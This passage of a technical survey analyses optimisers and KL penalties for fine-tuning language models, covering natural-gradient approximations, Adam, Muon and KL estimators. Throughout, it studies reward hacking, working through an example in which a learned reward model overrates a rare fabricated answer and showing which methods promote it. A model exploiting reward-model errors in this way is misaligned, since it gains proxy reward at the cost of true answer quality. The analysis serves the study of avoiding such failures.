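$$Fv = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y)\,\big(\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y)^\top v\big)\big].$$

As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a program can compute such products without ever building the matrix. The method then proceeds as follows.

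1. Start with $x = 0$, and set both the residual $r$ and the search direction $p$ to $g$.
2. Compute $Fp$ and move $x$ along $p$ by the distance $\alpha = r^\top r / p^\top F p$.
3. Subtract $\alpha F p$ from $r$, which leaves the part of $g$ that $x$ does not yet account for.
4. Add a multiple of the old search direction to the new residual, so that the next move does not undo the last one, and return to step 2.

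TRPO stops after ten rounds and scales $x$ to the KL limit. It then runs a line search, which shortens any step that breaks the limit or fails to improve the surrogate.

Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, consider this method too demanding for language models. It keeps five vectors, each with one number per weight, which together take 140 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at four bytes each. Adam already keeps three vectors of that length, the gradient and two running averages, so memory is probably the smaller obstacle. Each round also takes about as much computation as a backward pass, unless the program estimates the product from fewer samples. In their experiments, generating responses took 41% of each iteration and forward and backward passes took much of the rest, so ten extra backward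 passes would make an iteration several times longer.

### What damping and early stopping change

Damping and early stopping are used for stability and speed, but they also change which responses the update favours. In the three-response example, the exact natural gradient raises the logit of the overrated fabrication C three times as much as that of the good answer B, relative to the useless reply A. With the approximations, this ratio is much smaller.

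| Update at the reference model | Rise in C's logit per unit rise in B's |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.60 |
| Conjugate gradients, one round | 0.60 |
| Natural gradient with damping of 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Natural gradient with damping of 0.01 | 2.02 |
| Exact natural gradient | 3.00 |

One round of conjugate gradients only rescales the ordinary gradient, while two rounds solve this small problem exactly. Damping mostly affects C because C is rare. Its diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix is only about 0.01, so dividing by that entry plus a λ of 0.1 amplifies C far less than dividing by the entry alone. λ therefore affects how strongly a practical natural-gradient method promotes rare responses, and engineers usually choose it for numerical stability.

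### Factoring the matrix layer by layer

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces the Fisher matrix with one that is easy to invert. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Proximal Policy Optimization with Kronecker-factored Natural Gradients* (2018), K-FAC first treats the weights of different layers as independent, so the matrix has a separate block for each layer. It then approximates each block by a product of two much smaller matrices.

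Consider a layer that multiplies its input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. For a single token, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $W$ is $s a^\top$, where $s$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The exact block consists of averages of products of two entries of $a$ and two entries of $s$. K-FAC averages the inputs and the output gradients separately:

$$F_W \approx C_{\text{in}} \otimes C_{\text{out}}, \qquad C_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \quad C_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}[s s^\top].$$

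The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The approximation would be exact for single tokens if the inputs and output gradients were statistically independent. Its advantage is that the inverse of a Kronecker product is the product of the inverses, so the update for the layer is simply

$$C_{\text{out}}^{-1}\, (\nabla_W J)\, C_{\text{in}}^{-1}.$$

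For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block has 280 trillion entries, while the two factors together have 34 million, twice the number of weights in the layer.

*Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation* (2017) brought K-FAC to reinforcement learning with an algorithm called ACKTR, which clearly outperformed its counterpart with ordinary gradients. A more recent version, *KFCPO* (Lim and Yoo, 2025), updates running averages of the two factors with each minibatch and scales the step to a KL limit. It then measures the actual divergence, which the quadratic approximation can underestimate, and undoes the update if the divergence exceeds a threshold. Lim and Yoo trained simulated robots under safety constraints, not language models.

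Melo and colleagues argue that K-FAC would need too much memory for a language model. This is clearly true of the output layer, where a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens gives $C_{\text{out}}$ over 10 billion entries, or 40 gigabytes. For most other layers, the factors are closer in size to the weights, so they would need a lot of memory, but not obviously too much.

### Working with responses instead of weights

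A batch contains far fewer responses than the model has weights, and an algebraic identity takes advantage of this. Let $J$ be a matrix whose $n$ rows are the gradients $\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_i)$ of the sampled responses, and let $A$ be the vector of their advantages. The estimated Fisher matrix is $J^\top J / n$ and the estimated policy gradient is $J^\top A / n$. The Woodbury identity then gives

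$$\Big(\lambda I + \tfrac{1}{n} J^\top J\Big)^{-1} \tfrac{1}{n} J^\top A = J^\top (K + cI)^{-1} A, \qquad K = J J^\top, \quad c = n\lambda.$$

The left side inverts a matrix with a row for each weight, and the right side inverts one with a row for each response. For 64 responses, $K$ has 4,096 entries. The right side is an ordinary policy gradient with the vector $(K + cI)^{-1}A$ in place of the advantages. Each entry of $K$ measures the overlap between the gradients of two responses, and so how much an update that favours one also favours the other.

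The new advantages divide credit among similar responses. Suppose a response appears $k$ times in the batch, and its gradient has length 1 and does not overlap with those of the other responses. Each copy's advantage shrinks from $A$ to $A/(k + c)$, so the copies together contribute $kA/(k + c)$. With $c = 0.1$, thirty copies contribute $1.00A$ and a single copy contributes $0.91A$, whereas under the ordinary gradient thirty copies contribute thirty times as much as one. The natural gradient does not weight responses by frequency, and in a finite batch with small $c$ this means that a fabrication sampled once gets almost the same total weight as a good answer that has the same advantage and appears thirty times. At $c = 10$, the common answer gets about eight times as much weight as the fabrication.

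Sun (2026), in *Randomized Advantage Transformation (RAT)*, builds an algorithm on this identity. To avoid a matrix for the entire batch, RAT draws one minibatch at a time and refines its estimate $x$ of the natural gradient:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + J_b^\top \big(J_b J_b^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(A_b - J_b\, x\big),$$

where $J_b$ and $A_b$ are the gradients and advantages of the minibatch. The last bracket is the part of the advantages that the current estimate fails to predict, so the procedure gradually solves Kakade's regression. Sun proves that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor set by the noise in the advantages.

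In tests on simulated robots with separate policy and value networks, RAT matched or beat conjugate gradients and K-FAC on most tasks. An approximation that kept only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix did poorly on every task, which suggests that correlations between weights matter. RAT needed about 10 milliseconds per update for a simple robot, compared with 20 for conjugate gradients, 5.6 for K-FAC and 3.1 for PPO. For the most complex robot in the timing comparison, RAT needed 18 milliseconds and was only slightly faster than conjugate gradients. RAT worked best with batches of around 1,000 samples, because the batch size limits the rank of the estimated matrix.

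Sun did not test RAT on a language model, where memory would be a difficulty. Computing $K$ requires a separate gradient for each response, and 64 gradients for a model with one billion weights take up 256 gigabytes. Huo and colleagues avoid this by estimating the Fisher matrix from a single sample. But if $v$ is that sample's gradient and the policy gradient comes from the same sample, as in the formula they give, then

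$$\big(\lambda I + v v^\top\big)^{-1} A\, v = \frac{A\, v}{\lambda + \|v\|^2}.$$

The update has the same direction as the ordinary gradient and differs only in length. The method learned faster than several standard algorithms on control tasks, but this may be due more to better step sizes than to better directions.

### Rescaling each response: ISOPO

*ISOPO* (Abrahamsen, 2025) adapts these ideas to language models. One variant applies the Woodbury formula to each layer separately during the backward pass, so it only needs to store per-response gradients for one layer at a time. Like K-FAC, it ignores interactions between layers.

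The simpler variant does not combine responses at all. It measures how much each response's gradient would change the policy and divides by the result. The measure is the Fisher norm $\|v\|_F = \sqrt{v^\top F v}$, whose square is about twice the KL divergence caused by a step $v$. The update for layer $l$ is

$$u_l = \sum_y \frac{A(y)}{\sqrt{\|\nabla_l \ln \pi_\theta(y)\|_F^2 + \text{reg}_l}}\; \nabla_l \ln \pi_\theta(y),$$

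where $\nabla_l$ is the gradient with respect to that layer's weights and $\text{reg}_l$ prevents division by very small numbers. A response whose gradient would change the policy a great deal gets a smaller weight. Its advantage still multiplies the result, so an extreme score can still cause a large update. To estimate the norm cheaply, the program compares the response's gradient with gradients from individual token positions, on the rough assumption that those are uncorrelated.

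ISOPO thus rescales each response's gradient without changing its direction, and it still adds up contributions in proportion to how often each response appears. In the three-response example, with exact norms and no regularisation, C's logit rises by 0.68 for each unit rise in B's, compared with 0.60 under the ordinary gradient and 3 under the natural gradient. If the reward model overrates rare responses, this form of ISOPO should promote them only slightly more than REINFORCE does.

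Abrahamsen trained Qwen-3 0.6B without a KL penalty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The baselines were REINFORCE and GRPO, whose clipping he regards as another approximation to a natural-gradient step. At step 50, dividing by the Fisher norm had raised the validation score and reduced the KL divergence from the initial policy. Dividing by the gradient's Euclidean norm also raised the score but did not reduce the divergence. All runs used AdamW, which mostly cancels the overall scale of the gradient, so smaller gradients alone are unlikely to explain the lower divergence.

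The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one small model and a few runs per method. The learning curves for the simpler variant, which used a modified rescaling formula, show the best of three runs for the baselines and the best of two for ISOPO, so they are weak evidence of how a typical run performs. The reward depended on known answers, so a higher score at a lower KL divergence reflected better answers. With a learned reward model, the same pattern could also come from exploiting the reward model's errors more efficiently.

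### Masking tokens: CAPO

Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), the method of Melo and colleagues, uses the Fisher matrix to choose which samples to learn from, and leaves the direction of the update to Adam. To keep this affordable, it models only the last layer of the network, which multiplies an internal state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to produce the logits. For each sampled token, CAPO

- works out the step $\Delta W$ that this token alone would cause in the last layer
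- predicts the resulting KL divergence as $\tfrac12 (u^\top \Delta W h)^2$, where $u$ has an entry of 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others, minus the policy's probabilities
- predicts the change in expected reward, using the curvature of the objective as well as its gradient
- masks the token if either prediction falls outside preset limits.

None of these calculations requires a large matrix, and together they took less than 3% of the training time.

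The predictions are only moderately accurate. Their rank correlation with the estimated KL divergence was between 0.46 and 0.62. Melo and colleagues point out that CAPO only needs to identify the largest shifts, not predict their exact size.

The experiments compared CAPO with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers, no KL penalty and five runs per method. The standard GRPO setup used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1,152 responses per batch. An aggressive setup used a learning rate five times as high and batches one twelfth the size. Under the aggressive setup, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE all learned quickly, but their accuracy then collapsed to well below that of the original model, while CAPO remained stable. CAPO masked at most about 8% of tokens, early in training, and fewer than 2% later.

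CAPO needed 30 times fewer responses than GRPO on the MATH problems, and 9 times fewer on an average of eight test sets. Both figures compare CAPO under the aggressive setup with GRPO under the standard one. Much of the saving therefore comes from the aggressive settings, which CAPO makes usable. Clipping had no effect in the main comparison because each batch was used for only one update. When the team reused batches, GRPO with the usual clipping limit of 0.2 still collapsed, and tighter limits reduced performance.

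Melo and colleagues also prove that every update improves the expected reward if each accepted token has a large enough predicted gain. For responses of 1,024 tokens and the KL limit they used, that gain would have to exceed 8,500 times the largest possible advantage. In the experiments, CAPO accepted tokens with predicted gains between −0.01 and 0.01, so the guarantee does not cover those updates.

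With a learned reward model, CAPO's choice of which tokens to mask could affect reward hacking. If CAPO models the step as plain gradient ascent, the predicted divergence is proportional to $A^2 \|u\|^4 \|h\|^4$. With only two possible tokens, a sampled token with probability 0.01 has a predicted divergence about 100 million times that of one with probability 0.99 and the same advantage. CAPO would therefore mask surprising tokens with large advantages first, including tokens that begin rare responses, whether the responses are excellent or the reward model overrates them. The main experiments modelled Adam's steps instead, which changes these ratios, and nobody appears to have tested the effect on a learned reward.

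### Adam and Muon

Most language-model training uses Adam, which partly resembles a natural gradient. It divides by $\sqrt{v}$, and $v$, like the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, is an average of squared gradients. But Adam squares the gradient of a whole batch after multiplying by the advantages, so $v$ depends on the rewards as well as the policy. (The natural-gradient recipe in *Reinforcement Learning* also includes the advantages in its estimate of the Fisher matrix, so the estimate no longer measures KL divergence.) Adam also ignores correlations between weights and divides by $\sqrt{v}$ rather than $v$.

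Because of the square root, Adam only partly corrects for the scale of the weights. In the earlier example, storing C's logit as $10w$ made a plain gradient step change the logit a hundred times as much, but left the natural-gradient step unchanged. Adam's step in $w$ has the same size as before, so the logit changes ten times as much.

Both Adam and the newer optimiser Muon use momentum, a running average of past gradients. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes momentum as spreading each gradient's contribution over the current and later updates. Its theory combines momentum with the natural gradient but assumes an exact Fisher matrix.

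Muon treats the momentum for each weight matrix as a matrix $M$. The singular value decomposition $M = U \Sigma V^\top$ splits $M$ into directions whose strengths are the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$. Muon replaces $M$ with an approximation of $U V^\top$, in which every direction has strength 1. Since $U V^\top$ also equals $(M M^\top)^{-1/4} M (M^\top M)^{-1/4}$, Muon, like K-FAC, multiplies the gradient by a matrix on each side. But Muon computes these matrices from the averaged gradient alone, without statistics about how the policy's probabilities respond to the weights, and its step size does not correspond to any particular KL divergence.

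In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent performs through text. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, using three advantage estimators and a small KL penalty. For the smallest model, Muon at its higher learning rate achieved a success rate late in training that was 11 to 24 percentage points above that of AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, depending on the advantage estimator. At a lower learning rate, roughly equivalent to AdamW's, Muon's benefit was inconsistent.

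Much of the gain seems to come from larger steps. At the higher rate, Muon changed the weight matrices 3.53 times as much per update as AdamW did. The team then scaled Muon's updates down to about AdamW's size and repeated one of the comparisons with the smallest model.

| Optimiser | Update size relative to AdamW | Success rate late in training |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 38.4% |
| Muon, higher learning rate | 3.53 | 65.6% |
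| Muon, scaled to match AdamW | 0.80 | 25.5% |

Raising AdamW's learning rate did not reliably produce the same gain. In one of the smallest model's setups, learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and above eliminated nearly all of the model's success, so Muon apparently tolerates larger steps. But for the largest model, AdamW at 3 × 10⁻⁶ almost matched Muon, with late success rates of 94.0% and 93.6%. The scaled version of Muon also distributes its changes differently across layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of equalising the directions.

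Equalising the singular values of an update could be harmful when the gradient is noisy, because it amplifies weak directions that may contain only noise. Ruan and colleagues cite other work from 2026 that attributes Muon's failures on problems with checkable answers to this amplification. With a learned reward model, a weak direction might also reflect a few rare responses with high scores, and Muon would amplify it whether or not those scores were correct.

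### Evidence with learned reward models

None of these tests on language models used a learned reward model. Models were trained with ISOPO and CAPO on mathematics problems with known answers, and with Muon on rewards from a simulated environment. The tests of RAT, K-FAC and the single-sample method described above did not use language models.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that a version of the natural policy gradient converges quickly on the KL-penalised objective used with learned rewards. The proof covers log-linear policies, in which each response's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features, and treats the reward function as given. It therefore concerns how fast the optimiser maximises the proxy reward minus the KL penalty, not how good the resulting responses are.

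No published experiment appears to have compared the true reward that natural-gradient and ordinary-gradient methods achieve at equal KL divergence from the reference model. Researchers could train the same policy with both methods against the same learned reward model, then score the responses with a gold reward model at matched divergences. They would also need to vary the damping, since a λ of 0.1 removed most of the difference between the two gradients in the three-response example.

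## The KL penalty towards the reference model

The KL penalty affects which policy training can converge to, while the choice between the ordinary and the natural gradient affects the path the policy takes. The penalised objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate the optimal policy for a given penalty coefficient β.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, define the policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

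Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. If we put this expression into the objective in place of the score, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and the objective's maximum value is $\beta \ln Z$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a tilt of the reference policy towards high-reward responses. The optimal policy stays close to the reference model when β is very large and concentrates on the highest-scoring response as β approaches zero.

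The formula is easiest to interpret for a pair of responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Two responses with equal scores keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. A response that is $k$ times rarer than another under that model becomes the more likely of the two once its score is higher by more than $\beta \ln k$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a score difference of 1.4 is enough for a response that is a million times rarer.

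In the three-response example, with the useless reply A, the good answer B and the overrated fabrication C, the optimal policies are

| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700, 0.290, 0.010 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.618, 0.358, 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.572, 0.391, 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
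| 1 | 0.414, 0.467, 0.119 | 0.299 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.102, 0.312, 0.587 | 2.215 | 2.07 | −0.86 |

The expected true reward peaks near β = 1.9, but the expected proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so one cannot locate the peak from the proxy reward alone. C overtakes B at β = 0.59. At β = 1, the optimal policy has a higher objective value than the earlier policy that only shifted probability from A to B (0.52 compared with 0.42), but a lower expected true reward (0.23 compared with 0.57). Optimising the penalised objective more thoroughly can therefore make the responses worse.

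At the optimum, the penalised score, $r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, is the same for every response. At β = 1, it is 3 − 2.48 = 0.52 for C, 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 for B, and 0 + 0.52 = 0.52 for A, which gets a credit for having become rarer. All advantages are then zero, so the policy gradient vanishes. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses this equality in its proposed algorithm, AGRO, which trains the policy by reducing the variance of the penalised score across responses.

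*Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same relation. The difference between two responses' scores equals β times the difference between their log ratios to the reference model, because $Z$ cancels. The method substitutes this expression for the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence for each response, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, so training is a form of variational inference, which fits a convenient distribution to a posterior that is hard to compute.

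Under the Bradley-Terry model, $e^{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}$ is the odds that a person prefers the first response to the second. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by these preference odds. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by the tenth power of the preference odds, which would be correct if ten independent comparisons had given the same evidence. But the reward model's errors are not independent, so a small β counts the same error many times.

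The Bayesian reading separates failures where the posterior is the wrong target from failures where training does not reach it. At β = 0.5 in the example, the target gives C a probability of 59%, so a better optimiser would only bring the model closer to that target. Korbak and colleagues add that methods which filter a model's samples can approximate a posterior without training. For instance, we could sample from the reference model and accept each response with probability $e^{(r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. In the example, this accepts 27% of samples at β = 2 but only 1.7% at β = 0.5.

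Without the penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models because it needs a KL term to avoid this outcome. However, their argument concerns the optimal policy, and training may stop long before reaching it.

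They also acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, the expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for $\pi^*$ partly explains this. If the reference model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This derivation covers only policies that are optimal for some β, and the intermediate policies in a real run may not be.

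### Why stopping early can replace the penalty

With a separate logit for every response, a natural-gradient step of size η without a penalty multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta r(y)}$ and rescales. Starting from the reference model, $t$ steps give

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{t \eta\, r(y)}.$$

The proof is by induction. The formula holds at $t = 0$, and if it holds after $t$ steps, one more step multiplies by another factor of $e^{\eta r(y)}$ and gives the formula for $t + 1$. Comparing it with the formula for $\pi^*$ shows that $t$ unpenalised steps reach exactly the optimal policy for

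$$\beta = \frac{1}{t\eta}.$$

With steps of size 0.1, the policy passes through the optimum for β = 2 after 5 steps, the optimum for β = 1 after 10 and the optimum for β = 0.5 after 20.

Adding the penalty does not change this path. The natural gradient then uses the penalised score $r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. If $\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{a_t r(y)}$, the next step gives a policy of the same form with

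$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \eta\,(1 - \beta a_t).$$

For small steps, $a_t$ rises towards a limit of $1/\beta$. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, it reaches 0.65 after ten steps, and the policy at that point is the optimal policy for β = 1.54. A penalised run that ends early has therefore drifted less from the reference model than it would have at convergence.

In this idealised case, the penalty offers no better trade-off between reward and divergence than stopping an unpenalised run at the right time. The penalty helps when a run continues too long, because the policy settles at the optimum for β instead of moving towards the highest-scoring response.

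### Why networks depart from this result

An optimiser that follows the ordinary gradient takes a different path. In the earlier comparison at 0.049 nats, the natural step led to the optimal policy for β = 2, but the ordinary step had the higher expected true reward. With separate logits and β = 2, both gradients eventually converge to this optimum. When C is overrated, stopping the ordinary gradient early is therefore better than letting a penalised run converge.

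Shared weights may also prevent a language model from reaching $\pi^*$. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that prompt-by-prompt solutions are only approximate for a real language model, because the same weights determine its responses to many prompts. Different responses to a single prompt also share weights. If one weight raises the logits of B and C together, the best policy at β = 0.5 gives B 76% and C 2.6%, with an expected true reward of 0.71. With separate logits, the same β gave an expected true reward of −0.86. Sharing weights helps here because it ties C to a good answer, but tying a fabrication to other overrated responses could reduce the expected true reward.

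The policy also progresses at different speeds on different prompts. Razin and colleagues extended their gradient bound to the penalised objective, showing that the gradient for a prompt is small whenever the penalised scores of the policy's likely responses are almost equal. This is true at the optimum but can also be true far from it. A penalised run that converged would apply the same β to every prompt, but a run that stops earlier may have changed the policy a lot on some prompts and hardly at all on others, as if each prompt had its own β. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also gives each prompt a different effective step size.

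The usual penalised policy gradient can also fail when it is trained on old samples. Tang and colleagues tested it on responses drawn from the reference model instead of the current policy, in a small problem with a known optimum. The policy generally failed to converge to that optimum, but it did converge with AGRO.

### Estimating the penalty from samples

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so programs estimate it from the sampled ones. Let $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ for a response sampled from the policy. The three common estimators are

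$$k_1 = -\ln q, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12 (\ln q)^2, \qquad k_3 = q - 1 - \ln q.$$

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) traces $k_2$ and $k_3$ to an informal note by John Schulman. The simplest estimator, $k_1$, is the log ratio whose average defines the divergence. It is noisy, and its estimates can be negative although the divergence never is. Adding $q - 1$ to $k_1$ gives $k_3$, which is never negative and has the same average because $q$ averages to 1 under the policy. $k_2$ is also never negative, but it is biased.

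For an illustration, take a reference model that answers yes or no with equal probability.

| Estimator | Average (and standard deviation) when the policy says yes 60% of the time | Average (and standard deviation) when the policy says yes 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.020 (0.199) | 0.368 (0.659) |
| $k_2$ | 0.020 (0.004) | 0.285 (0.337) |
| $k_3$ | 0.020 (0.005) | 0.368 (0.674) |
| True KL | 0.020 | 0.368 |

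Near the reference model, the standard deviation of $k_3$ is about 1/36 that of $k_1$. Farther away this advantage disappears, because $q$ becomes large whenever the policy samples something it has made rare. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes reducing the noise by Rao–Blackwellisation, which averages over the possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the sampled one.

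### Penalties in the reward and in the loss

An accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee an accurate gradient. A change in the weights affects the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways, by changing which responses the policy samples and by changing the value of $k$ for each response:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}\big[k\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla k\big].$$

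Putting the estimator in the reward means subtracting $\beta k$ from the score and treating it as a constant, which produces only the first term. Putting the estimator in the loss and differentiating it produces only the second term, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling.

The table below shows the average gradient for each combination, treating the response as a single unit. The last column gives the average gradient with respect to the logit for yes in the yes/no example, when the policy outputs yes 90% of the time. Training subtracts this gradient, so a positive value moves the policy back towards the reference model.

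| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | $\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$, as intended | 0.198 |
| $k_1$ | Loss | Zero | 0 |
| $k_2$ | Reward | $\mathbb{E}[\tfrac12 (\ln q)^2\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta]$ | −0.101 |
| $k_2$ | Loss | $\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$, as intended | 0.198 |
| $k_3$ | Reward | $\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi_\theta)$ | −0.202 |
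| $k_3$ | Loss | $\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi_\theta)$ | 0.400 |

Placing $k_1$ in the loss imposes no penalty on average and only adds noise. Placing $k_3$ in the reward is worse, because it pushes the policy away from the reference model. Its value is 0.14 for "yes", which has become too common, and 2.39 for "no", which has become too rare. Subtracting these values from the scores penalises the rare answer more, which makes it even rarer.

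GRPO's version, $k_3$ in the loss, does pull the policy towards the reference model, but it minimises the divergence in the opposite direction. Tang and Munos give the resulting optimum, again for whole responses:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example at β = 1, this gives A 23%, B 14% and C 62%, with an expected true reward of −1.10. The intended penalty at the same β allows only 12% for C.

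The difference arises because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ weights each log ratio by the reference probability. It penalises the policy for abandoning common responses but hardly at all for making a rare one common. For the policy with 62% C, this divergence is 0.93 nats, while the intended $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 2.22 nats. With a learned reward model, using $k_3$ in the loss may therefore restrain rare, overrated responses much less than β suggests. The two divergences agree closely when the policy is near the reference model, so the difference should matter mainly in long or weakly penalised runs.

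Long responses complicate the choice further. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes the usual way to include the penalty in the reward, which is to subtract a KL penalty at every token and add the reward model's score at the last one. With $k_1$, the penalties for a response sum to its full log ratio, so the gradient includes an early token's effect on later divergence. Implementations that put the penalty in the loss usually apply the estimator to each token separately. Each token is then penalised for divergence at its own position but not for the later divergence it leads to, even if the gradient at each position is correct.

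All the averages in the table assume samples from the current policy. According to the PyTorch documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, if the tokens come from any other source, $k_3$ is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. Reusing a batch for several updates breaks this assumption, as does a numerical mismatch between the sampler and the trainer.

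### Experiments with the estimators

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching the known answer. Using $k_1$ in the loss gave the lowest reward for a given divergence, as expected, since this penalty has no effect on average. At β = 0.001, the correct token-level gradient and the gradient of $k_3$ in the loss produced similar curves, which Tang and Munos attribute to the small divergence.

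They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, a task that starts at a high divergence and has no reward. Training with $k_3$ in the loss made little progress, while the correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence. Gradients that also accounted for later tokens reduced it faster.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLOO on mathematics problems, with β from 0.05 to 1, and sampled every batch from the current policy. A program checked the answers, so they used no learned reward model.

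| Configuration | Gradient of the divergence between whole responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Unbiased | Stable, and the best accuracy of the four |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Biased (zero on average) | Unstable at several values of β |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Biased | Stable, but less accurate than $k_1$ in the reward |

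Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and variance caused the collapses with $k_3$ in the reward. The yes/no example suggests a more specific cause. In that example, the gradient of the $k_3$ penalty has the wrong sign and pushes the policy away from the reference model, which would accelerate the drift the penalty should limit.

They tested the models from the two stable configurations on additional mathematics problems and on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model trained with $k_1$ in the reward did 6% better on mathematics and 19% better on science, in relative terms, than the one trained with $k_3$ in the loss. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. Because Qwen gained more on science and Llama gained more on mathematics, the results are only weak evidence that a correct penalty preserves more general ability. Measurements of entropy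 and KL divergence did not explain the gains.

A separate test used the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the missing term of the gradient. Used this way, both $k_1$ and $k_3$ outperformed $k_3$ in the loss alone. This supports the view that the weaker performance came from the biased gradient rather than the choice of estimator itself.

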